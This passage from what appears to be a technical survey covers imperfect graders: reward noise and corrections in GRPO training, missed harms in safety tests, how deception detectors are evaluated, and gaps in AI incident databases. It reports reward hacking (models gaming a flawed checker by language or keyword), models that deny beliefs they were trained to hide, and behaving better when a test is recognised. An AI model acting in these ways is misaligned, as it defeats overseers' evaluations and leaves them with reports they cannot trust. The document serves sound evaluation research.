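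### Errors tied to particular tasks

The average error rate doesn't show how the errors fall within a group of attempts. Consider an invented task with eight attempts, of which four are correct:

| What the grader does (invented task) | Average advantage of correct attempts | Average advantage of wrong attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Makes no errors | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| Rejects one correct attempt | +0.77 | −0.77 |
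| Rejects all four correct attempts | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts the four wrong attempts and rejects the correct ones | −1.00 | +1.00 |

Wrongly rejecting one correct solution in a group of eight weakens the training signal. If a test rejects every correct solution, all eight rewards are equal and GRPO makes no update. If a wrong answer key matches the model's usual mistake, training reinforces that mistake. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) makes the general point that verifiers with equal error rates can preserve, reverse or erase the comparisons within a group.

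Scattered errors can be worse than errors that affect whole tasks. According to the survey, randomly flipping the rewards of up to 15% of groups reduced performance in that study by less than 2 points, while flipping 10% of individual rewards reduced it by 3.0–4.7 points. One reason may be that scattered errors create differences in reward where there should be none. If all eight attempts are correct and the grader rejects one, the rejected attempt gets an advantage of −2.65. Flipping all eight rewards would leave them equal and cause no update.

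Task-level errors do more harm when they keep rewarding the same wrong answer. Zhu and colleagues replaced correct reference answers with mistakes the model had made. Scores across five mathematics benchmarks fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. These errors all push the model towards an answer it already tends to give, whereas a randomly flipped group rewards many different wrong answers, so its errors probably cancel out to some extent.

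Errors tied to a feature of the answer can be worse still, because the model can learn to produce or avoid that feature. The survey describes experiments by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker rejected answers in English and the model began to answer in Chinese. When the checker accepted any answer that contained the word "python", true accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with correct rewards. The model didn't exploit a similar flaw that worked only half the time.

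### Which corrections helped

Replacing each reward $r$ with $(r-\rho_0)/(1-\rho_0-\rho_1)$ gives the right reward on average, but it has no effect in GRPO. With the invented example's error rates, a reward of 1 becomes 7/6 and a reward of 0 stays 0. Each reward's difference from the mean grows by the same factor as the standard deviation, so every advantage stays the same. A correction has to come after the normalisation or replace it.

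Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, avoided it. Their backward correction uses the formula above without normalising afterwards. Their forward correction gives recorded passes a weight of $\rho_1$ and recorded failures a weight of $\rho_1 - 1$, or 1/7 and −6/7 in the invented example. The weights of true successes average to zero (6/7 × 1/7 − 1/7 × 6/7), so training acts directly only on genuine failures, making them less likely. Successes become more likely as a result, because the probabilities of all answers add up to 100%.

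The forward correction needs only the false negative rate. To estimate it during training, Cai and colleagues sent a random fraction of the answers rejected by the rule-based checker to TinyV, a small model that looks for correct answers among them. In the invented example, if TinyV approved 10 of 40 randomly chosen failures, an estimated 100 of the 400 failures would be missed successes. The estimated false negative rate would be 100 out of 700 successes, or 1/7.

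They trained four models and averaged the scores on six mathematics benchmarks:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 20.3 | 45.2 | 12.6 | 25.2 |
| Rule-based checker | 31.6 | 50.8 | 15.9 | 41.1 |
| Model judge | 27.0 | 49.6 | 8.7 | 29.6 |
| Checker, with TinyV overruling some rejections | 30.1 | 51.2 | 14.1 | 39.3 |
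| Checker, with forward correction | 33.7 | 53.2 | 17.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction added 1.4 to 2.4 points to the plain checker's results. Letting TinyV overrule rejections lowered the score for three of the four models, perhaps because TinyV also approved some wrong answers. Xu and colleagues, who developed TinyV, had found that the same idea added 2.6 to 2.8 points, according to the survey.

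Cai and colleagues also tested artificial errors that depended on the answer's format. The checker accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of correct answers in ordinary formats and 45% in unusual ones. Without a correction, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 17.6% after training, below its untrained score. It scored 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward correction, even though both corrections assume constant error rates.

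Removing the noise may not explain all of the improvement. In a test with constant error rates, the forward correction worked almost as well with the wrong false negative rate. The correction also replaces GRPO's normalisation, and that change could help on its own.

El Mansouri and colleagues instead kept the normalisation but divided by an estimate of the true rewards' standard deviation. They also tested a variant of GRPO that skips this division. Correcting this variant added 2.3 to 6.7 points on school mathematics with two real reward models.

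Their results for ordinary GRPO are a reason to be cautious about the smaller gains. One comparison applied the simple correction, which normalisation cancels, so its score should have matched that of uncorrected training. With one reward model, it scored 72.8%, while uncorrected training scored 76.5%. The researchers take this as evidence that the correction needs both of its parts, but by their own algebra the 3.7-point difference must come from chance or from the implementation. This difference is larger than the full correction's 2.7-point gain over uncorrected training.

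Correcting for average error rates cannot repair a wrong answer key. Forward correction failed on Zhu and colleagues' bad labels even when it used the true error rates, and only rechecking the labels helped. For lenient code tests, Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the wrongly rewarded attempts.

Most of this evidence comes from Qwen models, which were used in 44 of the 46 surveyed studies that trained a model. Qwen models can improve even with random rewards, which raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Llama models gained little or got worse with random rewards. Researchers disagree about why, but one possible explanation is that Qwen memorised test problems. Good results from training a Qwen model with a faulty grader are therefore weak evidence that the grader's errors are harmless,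 unless the same experiment also tests random rewards and another family of models.

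## Missed harms in safety tests and incident databases

In a safety test, harmful behaviour is the positive class, so a false negative is a missed harm and makes the model look safer than it is.

### What "no harm recorded" can mean

When a test records no harm, the model may have understood a harmful request and declined it. It may also have tried to comply but lacked the skill, or produced output that stopped early or made no sense. Or the grader may have judged harmful behavior to be safe.

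When a safety test run ends without harm, it shows restraint only if the model declined to act. A run in which the model tried and failed is a true negative for an evaluator measuring how often this model causes harm today, but it is weak evidence about the next version, which may try the same thing and succeed. A run that stopped early is ambiguous, because the harm might have come later.

An evaluator can separate some of these cases by recording several facts about each run. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), a benchmark for models that process sound and images, five model judges record separately whether the model understood the request, whether it refused, and whether the response was harmful. When three people labelled 500 responses, their agreement with the judges' majority vote was lowest on harm (kappa 0.78). They agreed with one another only slightly more (0.84), so some responses were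 probably ambiguous for everyone.

### How many harms graders miss

To find out how often a grader misses harm, researchers compare its verdicts with people's. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) reports error counts for 5,000 decisions, each about one category of harm in one response. They imply this table:

| Human label | Grader flagged harm | Grader found no harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
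| Harmful | 70 | 76 | 146 |
| Harmless | 233 | 4,621 | 4,854 |
| Total | 303 | 4,697 | 5,000 |

In 93.8% of the decisions, the grader agreed with people about whether there was harm, but it missed 76 of the 146 harms, a recall of 48%. Harm was so rare that a grader that never flagged anything would have agreed with people 97.1% of the time. Because of its false alarms, the grader also reported about twice as many harms as there were, so an evaluator who compared only the totals would have thought it too strict.

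*Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) checked its judge, GPT-4o-mini, on 100 responses that the judge had called unsafe and 100 that it had called safe. People disagreed with one of the "unsafe" verdicts and 13 of the "safe" ones, so the judge caught 99 of the 112 harmful responses in this sample, or 88%. At the same error rates, its recall would be lower in most safety tests, which produce far more "safe" verdicts than this evenly split sample. For example, if the judge called 100 of 1,000 responses unsafe, it would catch 99 harmful responses and miss 117, a recall of 46%.

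The paper describes its harmful response rates as mild underestimates. In this calculation, a recorded rate of 10% corresponds to a true rate of 21.6%. The paper also argues that the judge's errors make the paper's training method look less effective than it is, because the judge would miss more harms from the comparison model, which is more harmful.

That argument holds if the judge misses the same share of each model's harms. But if 13% of each model's "safe" verdicts are wrong, a recorded rate of $r$ corresponds to a true rate of $0.13 + 0.86r$, and the true gap between two models is 14% smaller than the recorded one. People would have to check a sample of "safe" verdicts from each model to find out which assumption is closer to the truth.

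A low kappa doesn't necessarily mean that a grader misses many harms. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of chatbots acting as counsellors, a model judge had a kappa of only 0.33–0.39 against human experts but caught 91.5–95.2% of the responses they considered harmful. Most of the responses in the sample were harmful, so much of the agreement could have happened by chance, which lowers kappa.

Recall also depends on the type of harm. In *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, 34 of the 76 missed harms were in the sexual content category. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that models were generally poor at recognising unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit violence. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a grader will have the same recall on financial advice as on violent content.

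### The upper limit when no harm is recorded

Suppose a model takes 300 independent tests and the grader records no harm. If the model causes harm with probability $p$ in each of $n$ tests, the chance of no harm at all is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

For 300 tests, the limit is 1%. Medical researchers call this the rule of three and use it when a trial finds no serious side effects. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of such a trial to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for side effects, as well as how many patients they studied.

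For an AI test, the evaluator can include the first question in the formula. If the grader catches a share $s$ of harms, the chance of a recorded harm in each test is $p \times s$, and the limit becomes

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n \times s}.$$

With 300 tests and $s = 0.6$, the limit rises from 1% to 1.7%. With the 48% recall in the table above, it would be 2.1%.

The value of $s$ is uncertain. If the grader caught 60 of 100 known harms in a trial, its true recall could plausibly be as low as 50%, which gives a limit of 2%. The evaluator should also count only the tests in which the model had a chance to cause harm. If 60 of the 300 runs stopped too early for that, $n$ is 240, and with $s = 0.6$ the limit is 2.1%.

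### What independence requires

The formula treats each test as new evidence, but repeated attempts at the same scenario usually provide less new evidence because a model that declines once will probably decline again.

Garcia, Gregorich and colleagues (2017), in *Absence of Fluoride Varnish–Related Adverse Events in Caries Prevention Trials*, faced this problem with 2,424 young children who had received 10,249 dental treatments. Staff reached the parents after 8,548 of the treatments and found no harmful reactions related to the varnish. If the treatments were independent, the upper limit on the reaction rate would be 3/8,548, or 0.035%. But a child might react either every time or never, depending on whether they are sensitive to the varnish. Repeat treatments would then add no information, and the limit would be 0.148%.

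The adjustment for judges with correlated errors works here too. If each child or scenario has $k$ results with a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the evaluator divides the number of results by $1+(k-1)\rho$. Suppose the 300 tests are ten attempts at each of 30 scenarios:

| Correlation within a scenario (invented test) | Equivalent independent tests | Limit if the grader catches every harm | Limit if it catches 60% |
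|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1% | 1.7% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 5.5% | 9.2% |
| 1 | 30 | 10% | 16.7% |

The last column assumes that the grader's misses cluster in the same way, for instance because it overlooks the kind of harm a particular scenario produces. If its misses were random, it would probably catch at least one of ten harmful attempts.

With no recorded harms, an evaluator can't estimate the correlation, because there are no harms to check for clustering. Garcia and colleagues therefore published limits for correlations of 0, 0.5 and 1. An AI evaluator could do the same or, to be cautious, count each scenario as one test.

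If a grader misses every harm of some type, $s$ is zero for that type, and no number of clean tests can set an upper limit on how often that harm occurs. The limit also applies only to situations like those in the tests. If the model behaves better when it recognises a test, 300 clean results are weak evidence about ordinary use.

### Lies, mistakes and role-play

Evaluators can measure a grader's recall only against harms that people can recognise. For deception, even careful reviewers may be unable to settle the label, because it depends on what the model believed and was trying to do. A false statement may be a lie, a mistake or part of a role-play.

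Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. The paper focuses mainly on strategic deception, where a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve a goal. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice might not count as strategically deceptive, because it may have learned a fixed response without aiming to mislead them.

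Role-play is a second reason to doubt a failure label. One prompt in MASK, an honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret service agent at a facility that has had a security breach. The president asks whether the documents are secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that they were, which MASK would label as dishonest. But the model also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a story. When Smith and colleagues asked it who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The question itself may have prompted that guess, so the guess doesn't prove that the model had treated the original scene as fiction.

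A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and it kept to that identity under most questioning. Someone who compared its claim to be Qwen with Gemini's usual answer would call the claim a lie. Smith and colleagues think the model had probably accepted the new identity, partly because telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect.

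Labels are often assigned by comparing answers in this way. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes one part of the dataset Liars' Bench in which a model counts as lying if it chooses a different answer from the one it gives under neutral conditions. Smith and colleagues tried an earlier version in which the user asks a hazardous multiple-choice question and states a harmful purpose. Gemma 3 27B frequently chose a wrong answer and then told the user that it was trying to disrupt the plan. It probably would not have disclosed this if it had meant to deceive the user.

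The label "honest" can be just as uncertain. Some researchers label a run as deceptive only if the model states in its chain of thought that it intends to deceive. Such a statement is usually clear evidence, but this method labels any deception without one as honest, so a detector that recognises only stated intentions would get a perfect score on these labels.

### Later attempts to get reliable labels

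*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie more simply, as a false statement that the model believes to be false. A model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes that the sky isn't green. The paper surveys seven families of models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and finds limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

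They then trained 13 models of their own and looked for signs of the hidden belief in the models' reasoning and in other tasks. One model had learned to believe that the user is female and to deny knowing it. When asked to translate a sentence about a trip to the bakery into French, it reasoned that the user was female and used the feminine forms "allée" and "contente". When asked directly, it replied that it had no information about the user's gender.

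Three detectors that don't read the chain of thought did much worse on these models than on models that had only been told to lie. Their median balanced accuracy fell from 0.81–0.85 to 0.50–0.65. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies and the share of honest answers that a detector labels correctly, so 0.50 is no better than chance. A model that read the chain of thought scored 0.82, but the comparison favoured it because the researchers had used the chain of thought to verify the beliefs.

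Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is partly circular, since proving that a model is lying itself requires detecting lies. Every confirmed lie comes from a model that reveals its belief somewhere, so a lie detector can do well on confirmed lies and still fail on the kinds nobody has been able to confirm. A PU classifier trained on successes that the grader accepts has the same problem.

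*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of this uncertainty by using a narrower label. In its dataset of 163,016 transcripts, a positive is a statement that contradicts a fact established earlier in the transcript, such as the result of a tool the model has just used. A reader can check this without first testing what the model believes.

An estimated 0.74% of the labels are wrong, or about 1,200 transcripts. This estimate uses reference labels from Claude Fable 5, so it measures how well the original labels match those another model assigned under a similar definition. The original definition also excludes statements that are true but misleading, so a transcript can be correctly labeled negative even though the model misled someone.

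Uncertain labels affect the lie detectors trained and tested on them. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) gave models personas with false beliefs and found that detectors often failed on the resulting statements. The detectors also responded to features that only happened to accompany lies in their training data. Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning, which would treat the "honest" transcripts as unlabelled, wouldn't solve the problem because it needs confirmed lies as positives, and some of the recorded lies may be role-play.

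### How incidents reach a database

Researchers often study harms outside laboratories using public incident databases, which collect reports of AI systems that caused harm or nearly did. A system's absence from such a database is weak evidence that it is safe, because most harms are probably never recorded in one.

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) describes six filters that a harm must pass through to appear in an incident database. Someone has to be able to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, make a record that survives, and report it. The report then has to reach the database, and the case has to fit the database's definition of an incident. The losses compound, so if each filter let through 70% of the cases that reached it (an invented figure), only about 12% would appear in the database.

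The AI Incident Database (AIID) relies on people to submit reports, mainly news articles, which human editors then review. It listed 1,460 incidents when Mengesha and colleagues checked. Of the 5,866 submissions it had received, 84% came from 123 named contributors. Most of the contributors found the articles in their ordinary reading, though some searched for them.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) gets groups of articles from a news platform and uses language models to select the relevant ones. It listed 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, meaning events that could plausibly have led to an incident. AIM processes news in four-day windows, so an article that appears a week later may create a second entry for the same incident.

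Both databases therefore depend heavily on what journalists cover. Contributors submit a very small fraction of the incidents reported in the media to the AIID, and almost all of the articles they submit are in English, according to *From Incidents to Insights* (2025). *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, adds that such databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. A system may have no entries because few people use it, or because contributors don't read its users' local newspapers.

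Changes in the number of reported incidents over time are also hard to interpret. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) points out that public attention brings in more reports, while routine incidents gradually stop being news. Drug safety experts have a similar problem with voluntary reports of side effects. Regulatory guidance advises against using these reports to calculate how common a side effect is, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

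Reporting laws don't yet fill the gap. Mengesha and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported to authorities but doesn't require the authorities to publish them. Laws in California and New York cover only a few leading developers and the most serious events, and don't require public disclosure either.

Mengesha and colleagues also estimated that chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in 2.4 million conversations where US users sought support in 2024, and in 4 million in 2025. They found two matching entries in the AIID for 2024 and 12 for 2025, and half of the 2025 entries were about safety tests or general patterns rather than individual cases. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's published figures to other companies' chatbots, but even if they were a hundred times too high, the database would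 include only a tiny share of the cases.

The number of matching database entries rose sixfold, but by these estimates the share of relevant conversations with a bad response fell from 60% to 33%. The total number of bad responses grew because many more people were using chatbots. An analyst using only the database could easily have concluded that each conversation had become riskier.

### Estimating incidents that no database lists

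If two databases collect incidents independently, researchers can use their overlap to estimate how many incidents both have missed. Ecologists developed this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They catch and tag some animals, release them, and see what share of the next catch has tags.

Suppose that one database lists 200 incidents, another lists 150, and 50 are on both lists. Together they contain 300 different incidents. The second database caught 50 of the first one's 200, or 25%. If it also caught 25% of all incidents, the total is

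$$N = \frac{150}{0.25} = \frac{200 \times 150}{50} = 600,$$

and 300 incidents are on neither list. The 95% interval is about 480–710, even if the method's assumptions hold.

*Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* gives four conditions for using two lists to estimate how many cases both missed. The population must be clearly defined and closed, the analyst must be able to match records reliably between the lists, neither list may depend on the other, and every case must have the same chance of appearing in a given list.

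News-based databases violate the last condition. Suppose 1,000 incidents occurred and journalists covered 600 of them. One database includes a third of the covered incidents, and the other independently includes a quarter. They list 200 and 150 incidents with 50 in common, as before. The estimate of 600 is correct for the incidents journalists covered, but it leaves out the other 400.

Copying between databases also lowers the estimate. If the second database copied another 50 entries from the first, it would list 200 incidents, 100 of which would also be in the first. The estimate would fall to 200 × 200 / 100 = 400, although the number of real incidents hadn't changed.

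Mistakes in matching records usually raise the estimate instead. If the analyst failed to match ten of the original 50 shared incidents because their titles differed, the estimate would rise from 600 to 750. Duplicate entries in the monitor's list could also raise the estimate by making the list look longer.

*Estimating the number of injection drug users in greater Victoria, Canada* points out that an analyst with only two lists can't test whether they are independent. A third list lets the analyst model some of the dependence. In *Capture-Recapture Estimators in Epidemiology*, Braeye, Verheagen and colleagues (2016) simulated 5,000 cases of a disease and three surveillance systems that detected some of them. Each of the five estimation methods was biased in at least one scenario. In the most complex scenario, methods that allowed one detection to affect the chance of another came within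 20–30% of the true number.

More lists don't help if they all come from the same sources. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a collection of aviation accident records, dropped a plan to apply capture–recapture, which uses the overlap between lists to estimate how many cases they all missed, to two global accident lists. The corpus already included both lists, so the overlap would have reflected its own data processing. The paper concludes that modelling the dependence between the lists wouldn't solve this.

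Mengesha and colleagues think the AIID and the OECD monitor probably share many of their sources. If an analyst matched the entries carefully and removed duplicates, a capture–recapture estimate from these two databases would most likely be too low. It could serve only as a rough minimum for the total number of incidents.

For harms that are too common or too private to appear in the news, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems. A company could review a random sample of its conversations and measure how many known harms its reviewers catch. It would then have values for both $n$ and $s$, so even a sample with no recorded harms would give an upper limit on how often harms occur.
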